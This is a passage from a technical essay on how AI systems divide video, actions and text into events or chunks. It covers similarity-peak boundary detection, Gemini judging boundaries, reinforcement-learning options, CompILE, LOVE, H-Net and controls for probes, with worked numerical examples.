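Suppose a program takes six frames from the coffee film. The grinder runs in frames 1 to 3, the hand moves away from it in frame 4, and then sets the cone on the mug in frames 5 and 6. The similarities below are invented.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
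| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A 3 by 3 kernel has +1 in its top-left and bottom-right corners, −1 in the other two corners and 0 elsewhere. Centred on frame 4, it covers frames 3 to 5. The positive corners fall on the similarity of frame 3 to itself and of frame 5 to itself, both 1.0. The negative corners both fall on the similarity between frames 3 and 5, which is 0.3. The score is 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 1.4. The scores for frames 2 to 5 are 0.2, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0, so the program marks one boundary, at frame 4. (The kernel doesn't fit at frames 1 and 6.) Larger kernels compare several frames on each side, so a single blurred frame affects the score less.

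This is nearly the same comparison as in the simple detector that Shou and colleagues shuffled to make their null baseline. If the kernel weights all frames equally and the embeddings all have length one, the score is proportional to the squared distance between the average embedding before the moment and the average after it. Neither method predicts the later frames, since both use them to measure the difference, although Shou and colleagues describe this distance as a measure of predictability and cite event segmentation theory.

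The two methods nevertheless score very differently on Kinetics-GEBD with the same type of image network. At *d* = 0.05, the simple detector has an F1 of 0.396 and the similarity peaks have 0.717. Much of the difference seems to come from how many boundaries they mark. The detector has a precision of 0.836 and a recall of 0.259, while the peaks have a precision of 0.687 and a recall of 0.751. Kang, Kim and colleagues also found that their own system's F1 ranged from 0.273 to 0.703 depending on the rule for turning scores into boundaries.

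Their best rule finds the strongest boundary, cuts the matrix in two there, and repeats the search in each part until the parts are too short or no moment stands out. They also train a small extra network on these boundaries. Training makes nearby frames more alike if they are in the same segment and less alike if they are in different ones, so boundaries are clearer in the matrix for the next search. At the start, the system could find only boundaries with drastic visual changes. During training, its F1 score against people's boundaries rose from 0.332 to 0.703. This rise is informative because the system learns from its own guesses, and training could have reinforced bad ones.

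### Learning from human marks

Supervised detectors learn from the annotators' boundaries. Shou and colleagues' detector averages the embeddings of the five frames before a moment and, separately, the five frames after it, and a classifier uses the two averages to estimate the probability of a boundary. The detector reached an F1 of 0.625 when they trained the image network along with the classifier, but training failed when they kept the image network fixed. They concluded that ready-made embeddings do not fully capture event boundaries. However, a later method based on similarity peaks reached 0.717 with a fixed image network, so the failed training doesn't show how much information the embeddings contain.

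Kang, Kim and colleagues replaced their system's guesses with human marks to measure how much the marks help. With embeddings from a network trained on photographs, F1 rose only from 0.703 to 0.711. With embeddings from a network trained to recognise actions in video, it rose from 0.702 to 0.755, and then to 0.787 when a trained network also replaced the rule for choosing boundaries. Human marks seem to help more when the embeddings carry information about actions.

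Information about movement can help too. *Exploring High-Order Self-Similarity for Video Understanding* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to an existing supervised detector. The module compares small regions of each frame with regions of neighbouring frames to detect how things move. It then compares these movements with each other, which can group a hand with the pen it holds even though they look different. F1 at *d* = 0.05 rose from 0.769 to 0.794 on Kinetics-GEBD and from 0.601 to 0.685 on TAPOS. The larger gain on TAPOS makes sense, because an athlete can go from running to jumping with little change in the scene.

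### Gemini 2.5 Pro on short clips

Kang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 18,000 Kinetics-GEBD clips. They first gave the model timestamped frames from a whole clip and asked it for the boundaries. In a second test, they also supplied the similarity peaks and asked the model to correct the list by adding missing boundaries, shifting inaccurate ones, and deleting those it was confident were wrong.

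| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Boundaries marked per 100 annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.850 | 0.554 | 0.671 | 65 |
| Similarity peaks alone | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.717 | 109 |
| Similarity peaks corrected by Gemini | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 117 |

The final column gives the ratio of recall to precision. The combined method scored higher than the best earlier unsupervised system (0.713) but lower than the best supervised system in the comparison (0.796).

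Gemini's precision of 0.850 is only 0.113 higher than that of Shou and colleagues' shuffled boundaries, which came from other clips and scored 0.737 at the same tolerance. Gemini did much better overall, because the shuffled boundaries had a recall of only 0.218. But a program that marks few boundaries will often place them within half a second of an annotated boundary by chance, especially when the scorer can choose among five annotators.

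Kang and colleagues conclude that Gemini is better at refining a list of boundaries than at discovering them, and they may be right. For every 100 annotated boundaries, the peaks alone produced about 75 correct marks and 34 wrong ones, and the corrected lists had about 81 and 36. Gemini must have added more boundaries than it deleted, and it may also have moved some near misses to the right place, so the gain didn't come mainly from rejecting false boundaries.

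The list may have helped by indicating how finely to divide the clip. Without it, Gemini marked about two thirds as many boundaries as the annotators, which could reflect a tendency toward longer units. One test would be to give Gemini evenly spaced candidates, or just a target number of boundaries. If either helped as much as the similarity peaks, the useful information in the list would be its granularity.

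The instructions also listed the same kinds of change as the annotators' guidelines, such as a new action, a new object or a change in lighting, and specified boundaries one level deeper than the whole clip. So the experiment tests whether Gemini can apply the annotators' rules when asked. As with the stories, this is evidence only about naming boundaries.

### Judging boundaries in hour-long video

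For long first-person recordings, Kang and colleagues took candidate boundaries from similarity peaks and used Gemini only to accept or reject each one. They first compared frames four seconds apart to find broad changes, then used one frame per second to locate each change more precisely. For each candidate, they gave Gemini frames from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after.

The earlier comparison with ten people used these decisions. Gemini had accepted half of the 100 candidates, and removing those with tied votes left 87. Gemini's kappa with the majority was 0.394, sixth among the eleven judges and just below the human average of 0.415.

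The ranking is uncertain because the sample is small. A rough 95 percent interval for Gemini's kappa runs from 0.20 to 0.59, which includes every person's score. The people also had more information, since they watched two minutes of video around each candidate, while Gemini received at most 41 still frames. They were instructed to accept only changes that lasted for a while, which is hard to judge from the 20 seconds after a candidate.

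Gemini's kappa rose to 0.721 on the 23 candidates where all ten people agreed. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that most of its disagreements with people concern ambiguous cases. But Gemini still disagreed with all ten people on three of the 23. Comparing Gemini with people on these candidates is unfair to it, because the researchers selected them for the people's perfect agreement. A fairer test would take candidates on which any nine people agreed and compare how often the tenth person and Gemini disagreed with those nine.

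The published percentages also imply that the majority accepted 17 of the 41 candidates Gemini had rejected and rejected 9 of the 46 it had accepted. Gemini was therefore stricter than the majority on this sample.

### A benchmark made by the same pipeline

Kang and colleagues used this procedure to label a new benchmark, EgoBoundary. It has 266 hours of first-person video with 5,282 boundaries, which Gemini accepted from 6,364 candidates. If the human sample is typical, a majority of people would reject about a fifth of these boundaries. Others are probably missing, because Gemini could not add a boundary where there was no similarity peak.

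On the 13 hours of this video that the researchers divided by hand, the advantage over even spacing also holds at stricter overlap thresholds.

| Method | F1 at overlap 0.5 | F1 at overlap 0.7 | F1 at overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity peaks | 0.763 | 0.619 | 0.439 |
| Peaks accepted by Gemini | 0.828 | 0.711 | 0.526 |
| Even spacing, same number as accepted peaks | 0.246 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

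Most of the advantage comes from the similarity peaks, and Gemini adds a smaller but consistent improvement. However, these 13 hours have only one set of human boundaries, so it is unclear how closely two people would agree on them.

Other detectors did poorly on EgoBoundary. A supervised detector trained on 35 of its videos reached an F1 of 0.478 at an overlap of 0.5 on the other seven, and the best unsupervised result was 0.312. Kang and colleagues present these scores as evidence that long videos are difficult, which may partly explain them, but a detector also scores well on this benchmark by reproducing the pipeline's choices. A detector that found a real boundary missed by the similarity peaks would lose points. The benchmark needs more human labels before a low score can show that a method's boundaries differ from people's.

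### Choosing all the boundaries together

Casanova and colleagues also look for changes in embeddings, but their method, STITCH, considers the whole clip when choosing boundaries. It divides the clip into half-second windows and uses InternVideo2, a network trained on video and text, to turn each window into an embedding. It then searches for the division with the lowest total cost:

total cost = variation within segments + *β* × number of boundaries

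This is called change-point detection. Each extra boundary reduces the variation within segments but adds a penalty, *β*.

A standard measure of variation for a segment of *n* frames is *n* − *S*/*n*, where *S* is the sum of all the similarities in the segment's block of the matrix. In the six-frame example, the variation is 2.47 for the whole clip as one segment. Cutting the clip after frame 3 gives two segments with values of 0.20 and 0.67, a total of 0.87. If every segment must have at least two frames, a second boundary can reduce this total by at most another 0.27. The method will therefore mark exactly one boundary if the penalty *β* is between 0.27 and 1.60. A lower *β* produces smaller units.

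STITCH is "training-free" in that its network is not adjusted for the task. But Casanova and colleagues used the training clips of each dataset to choose *β*, which they set to 0.03 for Kinetics-GEBD and 0.07 for TAPOS. Human marks therefore influenced how finely STITCH divides each kind of video.

| Method | Trained on human marks | Kinetics-GEBD, *d* = 0.05 | Kinetics-GEBD, average | TAPOS, *d* = 0.05 | TAPOS, average |
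|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH | no | 0.699 | 0.839 | 0.312 | 0.448 |
| FlowGEBD | no | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.375 | 0.623 |
| Simple before-and-after detector | no | 0.396 | 0.527 | 0.360 | 0.543 |
| Supervised detector with movement module | yes | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.685 | 0.766 |

FlowGEBD uses optical flow, which measures how parts of the picture move from one frame to the next. It does slightly better than STITCH on Kinetics-GEBD and much better on TAPOS. STITCH also does worse on TAPOS than Shou and colleagues' simple detector from 2021, which uses an image network trained on photographs. So learning how videos relate to text didn't help STITCH's larger network find the parts of a sporting action.

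*Worth Remembering* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, reports a similar weakness in its own surprise-based detector. It attributes this partly to boundaries in TAPOS that are "semantic rather than generic", such as those between running, jumping and landing in a triple jump. It also says that methods that can look ahead have an advantage on TAPOS. But STITCH can look ahead and still does poorly. FlowGEBD does better using movement alone, so a system may not need to recognise the actions to find the boundaries between them.

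### Cuts, camera movement and new objects

A model's boundary can match the annotators' without marking a change of activity. In Kinetics-GEBD, annotators attributed 63.6 percent of boundaries to a change of action. They attributed the rest to other causes, including cuts, new people, new objects and changes in lighting, or to a combination of causes. They also marked camera pans and zooms when these introduced something new. Even a "change of action" could be a runner turning or the start of another push-up.

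Cuts alone cannot explain the best results. A program designed to find cuts has a recall of 0.170 on Kinetics-GEBD at *d* = 0.05, and only 0.018 on TAPOS. But cuts are one kind of visual change, and the boundaries with the largest changes may be the easiest for every method to find. Hwang and colleagues' supervised detector can divide the same clip in several ways, and in their examples, boundaries with significant scene changes appeared at every setting shown.

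Detecting visual change can produce high agreement with people on this benchmark without a network that represents events. The similarity-peak method reached an F1 of 0.717, higher than Gemini's alone, using an image network that learned from photographs and processes each frame separately. That network cannot represent grinding as something that starts and ends, so the boundary appears only when the kernel compares the embeddings. Whether video networks contain features that last for a whole event is a separate question.

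The benchmark would be more informative if it gave a separate score for each cause of a boundary, which the annotators recorded. A system that found changes of action in a continuous shot as reliably as it found cuts would be better evidence than one that reached the same overall F1 by relying on cuts. Kang and colleagues also show a few cases where the picture changes but the activity doesn't. In one, Gemini rejected a boundary because only the camera view had changed while the person kept walking along the same path. Testing Gemini on many such cases would show how consistently it ignores misleading visual changes. The opposite case, where a new activity begins with little visual change, also needs testing, but EgoBoundary is poorly suited to this because all its candidate boundaries come from changes in the picture.

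Most of these detectors return only times and do not identify what each chunk is. Casanova and colleagues also use STITCH's chunks to find moments that match a written description. They compare the description's embedding with those of the windows in each chunk and choose the chunk containing the closest match. For 32.9 percent of 17,505 descriptions from ActivityNet Captions, a set of everyday activity videos, the chosen chunk overlapped the correct moment by at least half. The embeddings therefore carry some information about content as well as change. Researchers could repeat the search with chunks of equal length to find out how much the chunk boundaries contribute.

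## Can a network be built to declare its own chunks?

A designer can give a network a variable that records the current chunk, so nobody has to infer chunk boundaries from the network's behaviour. Cooper and Shallice did this with their coffee-making schemas, but wrote every schema by hand. Later designers specify only the form of a chunk and let training determine what each chunk contains and where it ends.

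One widely used form of chunk comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option as a course of action with three parts. The starting set lists the situations in which the agent may begin the option. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the stopping rule gives the probability that the option ends in each situation. A coffee-making agent, for example, might be allowed to start the option "grind the beans" whenever beans are within reach and the grinder is empty. The stopping probability would be near 0 while whole beans remain and near 1 once they are all ground.

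A further policy chooses among the available options. The agent follows the chosen option until it stops, then chooses again. A log of these choices gives the start, end and number of each chunk, so options are explicit by the definition used here. The number also selects the policy that produces the actions, so overwriting it can change what the agent does for several steps. (It would change nothing if two options had learned the same policy.)

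### Learning when to stop

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how an agent can learn each option's policy and stopping rule from reward. The designer needs to specify only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, so the agent has no starting sets to learn.

The stopping rule depends on two estimates of future reward. *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the value of continuing option *o* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the average value of choosing an option afresh. The difference is the option's advantage:

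*A*(*s*, *o*) = *Q*(*s*, *o*) − *V*(*s*)

If continuing to grind is worth 0.8 and choosing afresh is worth 0.6, the advantage is 0.2, so training lowers the probability of stopping. Once the beans are ground, continuing might be worth only 0.5, so the advantage is −0.1 and training raises that probability. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on this method for networks that send each input to a few of their many sub-networks.

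Bacon and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated building with four rooms. The goal was in a doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in one of the rooms. Over 350 runs, the agent with options recovered from the change faster on average than two agents that chose single actions. Its options were also more likely to stop near doorways, where a person might divide the route too, although nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals. However, the first goal was in a doorway, which may explain part of the pattern.

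### Two ways for options to collapse

Learned options often degenerate in one of two ways. An option may stop after every step, so the agent is in effect choosing single actions, or one option may run for the whole episode and contain the entire task.

Reward alone doesn't rule out an agent that uses only single actions, or one that uses a single option for the whole task. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent can already achieve the best possible result with single actions. A single option with a good enough policy can achieve it too. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) warns that options learned only for reward tend to disappear in the long run.

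The advantage formula shows why options are at particular risk of shrinking to single steps. If the agent always chooses the most valuable option, *V*(*s*) equals that option's value, so no option can have a positive advantage. Training can then push stopping probabilities up but not down.

Harb and colleagues counter this by giving the agent a penalty, *η*, each time it switches options. They take the idea from Herbert Simon's work on decision makers with limited time and computing power. Choosing an option requires deliberation, whereas following one takes little computation. With the penalty, the stopping rule depends on *A* + *η* instead of *A*. If *η* is 0.05 and the current option is worse than the alternative by 0.03, the sum is positive (0.02), so training favours continuing.

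Longer options spread the cost over more steps. For an option that continues with the same probability *κ* at every step, the average cost is

cost per step = (1 − *γκ*)*η*

where *γ* is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. With *γ* = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step costs *η* per step. An option that continues with probability 0.9 costs only 0.109*η*.

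Setting *η* too high causes the opposite collapse. If *η* exceeds any possible disadvantage, *A* + *η* is always positive, and training lowers the stopping probability everywhere. Harb and colleagues report better performance and more interpretable options in Atari games, but the length of those options depends partly on the designer's choice of *η*.

### Finding segments in demonstrations

An agent can also learn chunks by imitating recordings, without any reward. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, trained a network on unlabelled demonstrations of several tasks performed in a row. The network processes each recording as follows:

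1. It reads the situations and actions and estimates where the first segment ends.
2. It gives that segment a code from a fixed list.
3. It masks out the segment and repeats the process on the rest of the recording.
4. For each segment, a policy tries to reproduce the actions from the current situation and the segment's code.

During training the boundaries are soft, meaning a step can belong partly to two segments. A small shift in a boundary then changes the error smoothly, so training can improve the boundary's position. After training, the network uses sharp boundaries.

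Both collapses can still reproduce the actions well, so CompILE favours segments of a typical length, *λ*. It gives a segment of *k* steps a prior probability proportional to

*λ*^*k* e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

If *λ* is 4, this is 0.195 for a segment of four steps, 0.073 for one step and 0.0006 for twelve. The researchers also told the network how many segments to find.

One test used a simulated arm that touches coloured targets in a set order. The network trained on recordings with three targets and then had to divide new recordings with three or five targets. A simpler method placed boundaries wherever the demonstrator's action was unlikely, much as a surprisal-based method would in text.

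| Method | F1, three targets | F1, five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable actions | 0.390 | 0.449 |
| CompILE | 0.743 | 0.693 |
| CompILE, with correct codes in training | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CompILE, with correct boundaries in training | 0.999 | 0.995 |

These scores count only exact matches. Giving the network the correct codes helped almost as much as giving it the boundaries. Once it had learned which target each segment was for, it could identify where the segments ended.

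In another test, an agent visited or picked up objects on a 10 by 10 grid. CompILE reliably found the boundaries between pick-ups, but Kipf and colleagues found that its codes mostly stood for places on the grid, whereas the task lists named types of object. "Go to the top left" and "fetch the tree" can describe the same recording and end at the same moment, so a boundary score cannot distinguish them. They would differ if the tree were somewhere else.

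The learned segments were still useful. Kipf and colleagues gave an agent the learned policies as extra actions, and it was the only agent to master the pick-up tasks when the reward came only at the end.

### Choosing units by description length

A preferred length favours units of about that size, whether or not they recur. An alternative is to favour the units that give the shortest description of the recordings, which makes repeated runs of actions worth storing.

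Consider a waiter who adds three spoonfuls of sugar to each of two cups. He scoops (S), tips (T) and stirs (M) for each spoonful, then passes the cup (P):

STMSTMSTMPSTMSTMSTMP

A description of this string consists of a list of units and a message that gives their order. There are four possible actions, so defining a unit takes two bits per action. In the message, an efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a unit that occurs with probability *p*. The totals below leave out the small number of bits needed to state lengths and probabilities.

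| Units stored | Units in message | Cost of definitions | Cost of message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, M, P | 20 | 8 bits | 37.9 bits | 45.9 bits |
| STM, P | 8 | 8 bits | 6.5 bits | 14.5 bits |
| STMSTMSTMP | 2 | 20 bits | 0 bits | 20.0 bits |
| The whole string | 1 | 40 bits | 0 bits | 40.0 bits |

When the 20 actions are sent one at a time, S, T and M each have a probability of 0.3 and P has a probability of 0.1, so each action takes 1.90 bits on average. Storing STM as one unit leaves eight units to send, at an average of 0.81 bits each. Both collapses give a longer description than this, because sending single actions makes the message long and storing the whole sequence as one unit makes the definition long.

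The best unit also depends on the amount of data. If the waiter serves two more cups in the same way, the description that uses STM grows to 21.0 bits. Storing the routine for a whole cup still takes 20 bits, so it becomes the better choice. Description length therefore gives a reason to choose a particular granularity, but people might still prefer another.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, apply this idea to neural networks in a method called LOVE. At every step, one variable records whether a new option begins and another records which option is active. Training reduces

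code length = options used per recording × entropy of the options

while requiring the network to reproduce the recorded actions well. (The entropy is the average number of bits needed to name an option.) Starting a new option at every step makes the first factor large.

LOVE's code length leaves out the definitions of the options, so using a single option for everything would give a code length of zero. The requirement to reproduce the recorded actions prevents this. In the recordings used for testing, agents pick up different objects, but the network isn't given their instructions, so one policy cannot predict which object an agent will approach next. If the recordings included the instructions, one policy might be able to follow them all, and the objective would then no longer favour separate options.

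Jiang and colleagues compared LOVE with methods that only maximize the probability of the recorded actions. They used 2,000 recordings from a grid world like CompILE's, each with three objects to pick up. The methods all learned to reproduce the actions, but they placed the chunk boundaries very differently.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTA, maximizes probability only | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
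| VTA with a minimum option length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| DDO, maximizes probability only | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| DDO with a minimum option length | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Without a minimum length, VTA and DDO started a new option at almost every step. Their F1 of 0.32 is the same score as marking every step as the start of a new option. LOVE was also trained with a minimum length of three steps, because it had trouble escaping from single-step options. But the other methods improved only slightly with the same minimum, so the minimum can't explain most of LOVE's advantage.

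In a simpler test on sequences of coloured frames, without a minimum length, LOVE had an F1 of 0.91 and VTA had 0.82. LOVE occasionally achieved a code shorter than the ideal one by reproducing the frames imperfectly. Too much pressure to compress can therefore favour chunks that leave out part of what happened.

The researchers also gave the learned options to agents facing new tasks. DDO's options with a minimum length moved the agent towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places. They still helped an agent learn to collect three objects about as quickly as LOVE's options did. When the task required five objects and gave a reward only at the end, only the agent with LOVE's options succeeded. Options can therefore be useful without sensible boundaries, and better boundaries may help only in harder tasks.

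How much LOVE helps also depends on the task. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) measured how much experience an agent needed with LOVE's options, as a fraction of what it needed without them. The fraction was 0.00023 in an environment based on CompILE's, but 0.64 for a sliding-tile puzzle and 0.73 for a small Rubik's cube. Solutions to the puzzles were harder to compress, so options had less repeated structure to capture. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) adds a similar compression term to merge short segments into longer, reusable ones.

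### Learned units in text

Networks that process text can also have boundary variables. In 2016 Junyoung Chung, Sungjin Ahn and Yoshua Bengio introduced the hierarchical multiscale recurrent network, which has an on/off boundary variable in its layers. When the variable switches on, the layer passes a summary to the layer above and resets. Otherwise the layer above keeps its state. Higher layers therefore update less often, at times set by the learned boundaries.

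Training such variables is difficult because they jump between on and off, and a small adjustment to the network may not change them at all. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, say that earlier networks that learned boundaries along with everything else were too unstable to make large. Their own design, H-Net, worked with more than a billion parameters. It reads bytes, which in English text are mostly single letters and spaces, and has four main stages:

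1. An encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the preceding text.
2. A routing module compares each vector with the one before and marks the boundaries.
3. The main network processes only the vectors at the boundaries.
4. H-Net copies each result forward until the next boundary, and a decoder uses it to predict the next byte.

The routing module multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix to get *q* and the previous vector by another to get *k*. It then calculates

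*p* = ½ × (1 − cos(*q*, *k*))

where cos(*q*, *k*) is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. H-Net marks a boundary when *p* is at least 0.5.

For example, if *q* is (3, 4) and *k* is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and *p* is 0.02, so there is no boundary. If *k* is (3, −4), the cosine is −0.28 and *p* is 0.64, so there is a boundary. This resembles the comparison of neighbouring frames in video, except that H-Net learns its matrices while learning to predict text, so training determines which changes count as boundaries.

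H-Net also blends the result for an uncertain chunk with the result for the previous one. At *p* = 0.64, the blend is 64 percent the current chunk's result and 36 percent the previous one's. This gradual blending lets training adjust the boundaries. Without it, the number of boundaries fluctuated severely and predictions got worse.

The same two collapses can occur here, since H-Net could mark nearly every byte or hardly any. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours one boundary in every *N* bytes:

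penalty = *N*/(*N* − 1) × [(*N* − 1)*FG* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)]

*F* is the share of bytes marked as boundaries, and *G* is the average value of *p*. Training cannot adjust *F* directly because each mark is either on or off, but it can adjust *G*. With *N* = 6 and *F* equal to *G*, the penalty is 6 if every byte is a boundary, about 1.2 if almost none are, and 1 at the target of one in six.

The penalty influences the rate but doesn't determine it, partly because its training weight is only 0.03. An H-Net with a target of six bytes per chunk settled at 4.8 bytes, where the penalty is about 1.01. GPT-2's standard vocabulary averages a similar 4.6 bytes per unit.

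One version of H-Net placed most of its boundaries at spaces. Another, with two levels of chunking, used units of about seven bytes at its upper level, including single words and the phrases "such as" and "the backbone". When the researchers removed the spaces from a passage, H-Net often still divided it between words, so it was not simply detecting spaces.

These units are the size of words or short phrases, not events. The first step of the coffee routine, "Fill the kettle at the tap", is 26 bytes long and would take about four chunks of average length. A unit for heating the water would have to span many such chunks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that more levels could produce clauses and sentences, but the networks they describe have at most two.

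They also compared learned boundaries with simpler rules. Bits per byte is the average surprisal of each byte, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| How the network divides the text | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Every six bytes | 0.780 |
| At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 |
| Learned boundaries, one level | 0.755 |
| Learned boundaries, two levels | 0.743 |

The learned boundaries clearly do better than even division, a useful null model, but they do no better than a rule that cuts at spaces when the network has only one level. Adding a second level helps, perhaps because an extra level is useful wherever the cuts fall. Testing a two-level network with cuts at fixed intervals would help settle this.

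H-Net's chunks are only partly explicit by the definition used here. Anyone can read where they start and end, but a chunk's only identifier is a vector of more than a thousand numbers. Finding out what the vector stands for, or whether two chunks are of the same kind, requires further analysis.

### Action chunks in robotics

"Action chunking" in robotics usually means that a policy outputs a fixed number of actions at once. Two systems in a 2026 comparison trained on windows of 16 and 32 actions. The window length, rather than the activity, determines where each chunk ends. A window of four steps would split the coffee routine after steps 4 and 8, putting taking the beans and grinding them in different chunks. So outputting several actions together doesn't show that a policy treats them as a meaningful unit.

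Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* and tried to align the windows with events. A world action model predicts how a scene will look and uses the prediction to choose a robot's actions. The researchers divided training recordings into interactions, such as grasping an object, and the transitions between them. No chunk could cross an event boundary. They kept every frame of the crucial part of each interaction, such as the gripper making contact, and fewer frames of the rest.

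In one of their examples, a robot reaches for an object over 30 frames and then grasps it over 20, ten of which show the crucial contact. With four frames per chunk, the reach becomes one chunk and the grasp becomes three: its first frame, the ten contact frames and its last frame. So even here, a chunk is not always a whole event.

A procedure outside the model sets the event boundaries by replaying each recording in a simulator and using physical contacts and tests of success to find the events. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, drafted the specifications for each task, and people corrected them. The model controlling the robot has no access to these boundaries when the robot acts. It outputs a fixed number of actions and predicts which ones are padding to skip, but its output doesn't mark when a grasp begins.

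Aligning the training chunks nevertheless helped on a benchmark of 35 simulated tasks with moving objects. The three versions below used the same recordings and the same total number of action slots.

| How the researchers sampled the recordings | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Evenly across each recording | 29.2% |
| Evenly within each event | 39.6% |
| By event, keeping the crucial frames | 42.8% |

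Most of the gain comes from respecting event boundaries, but doing so also changes how many frames each part of a recording receives. Shuffling the boundaries while keeping the event lengths would help separate the two effects. In three tasks on a real robot, the event-aligned model succeeded in 34 of 75 attempts and the model it was based on succeeded in 33, so the advantage in simulation did not clearly carry over.

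### Testing a declared chunk

Options, CompILE, LOVE and H-Net all have chunk boundaries that researchers can log without fitting a probe. These boundaries are explicit by construction, but researchers still have to show that they are meaningful.

A researcher could test an option or a CompILE code by stating in advance what it does and where it stops, then running it from many new situations. If a code supposedly means "fetch the tree", the agent should still fetch the tree after the tree has moved across the grid. CompILE's location codes would probably fail this test, even though its boundaries were good.

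Testing the learned boundaries requires a null model, such as a second network trained from the start with shuffled chunks of the same lengths. This is fairer than moving the boundaries of a finished network, because the rest of that network has adapted to the original ones. If the second network performs as well as the first, the benefit comes from working in chunks of that size, not from where the learned boundaries fall. The same comparison would apply to a switching controller added to a frozen network, except that only the controller would need retraining.

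## How can a feature that spans time be told from a run of similar moments?

Most video networks have no variable that explicitly marks a chunk, so researchers have to search the activations for signs of one. Suppose they find a feature, meaning a direction in the activations, that stays high for twenty seconds while somebody in the coffee film grinds beans. The feature may represent the grinding as one stretch of time. Or it may respond to each frame separately and stay high only because a hand on a grinder looks much the same from one frame to the next.

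### Probes that learn the labels themselves

A probe can predict a boundary that the network doesn't represent, for instance by memorizing that "take the beans from the cupboard" nearly always starts a new part.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorize. In their control task, they give every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize one for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

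They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language network.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech about equally well. But the largest also learned almost any labels it was given, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank a network's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

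Other researchers agree that a baseline is needed but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which makes pure memorization the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the activations may already make such labels easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how briefly the labels can be described using the activations, instead of comparing accuracies.

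A probe for event boundaries could take an obvious shortcut by relying on position in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut in probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers patch it into a model. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. Researchers could test a probe for boundaries in recipes the same way, by shuffling the labels of all the fourth steps among different recipes. The real probe could then not beat the control just because new parts often begin at step 4.

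### Slow signals that fall into blocks

Any signal that changes slowly will look as if it has events. The digits of pi have no events, but averaging five neighbouring digits at a time gives a smooth series. Sorting the first 15 averages into a low and a high cluster produces three blocks:

2.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6, 5.4, 5.0, 4.2, 5.4 | 6.0, 6.4, 7.6, 7.2, 6.0 | 4.8, 5.0

Without the averaging, the digits at the centres of the same windows fall into seven shorter blocks. Neighbouring averages share four of their five digits, so they tend to be close in value and end up in the same cluster.

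A common check is whether moments in the same event are more alike than moments in different events. This check also fails for slow signals. Suppose we cut the series after every third value, regardless of the values. The table gives the average difference between two values.

| Pairs compared | Same block | Different blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| One step apart | 0.74 | 0.70 |
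| Two steps apart | 1.08 | 1.25 |

Over all pairs, values in the same block seem much more alike, but only because they are closer together in time. At equal distances most of the difference disappears. (The remaining gap at two steps comes from only 13 pairs.)

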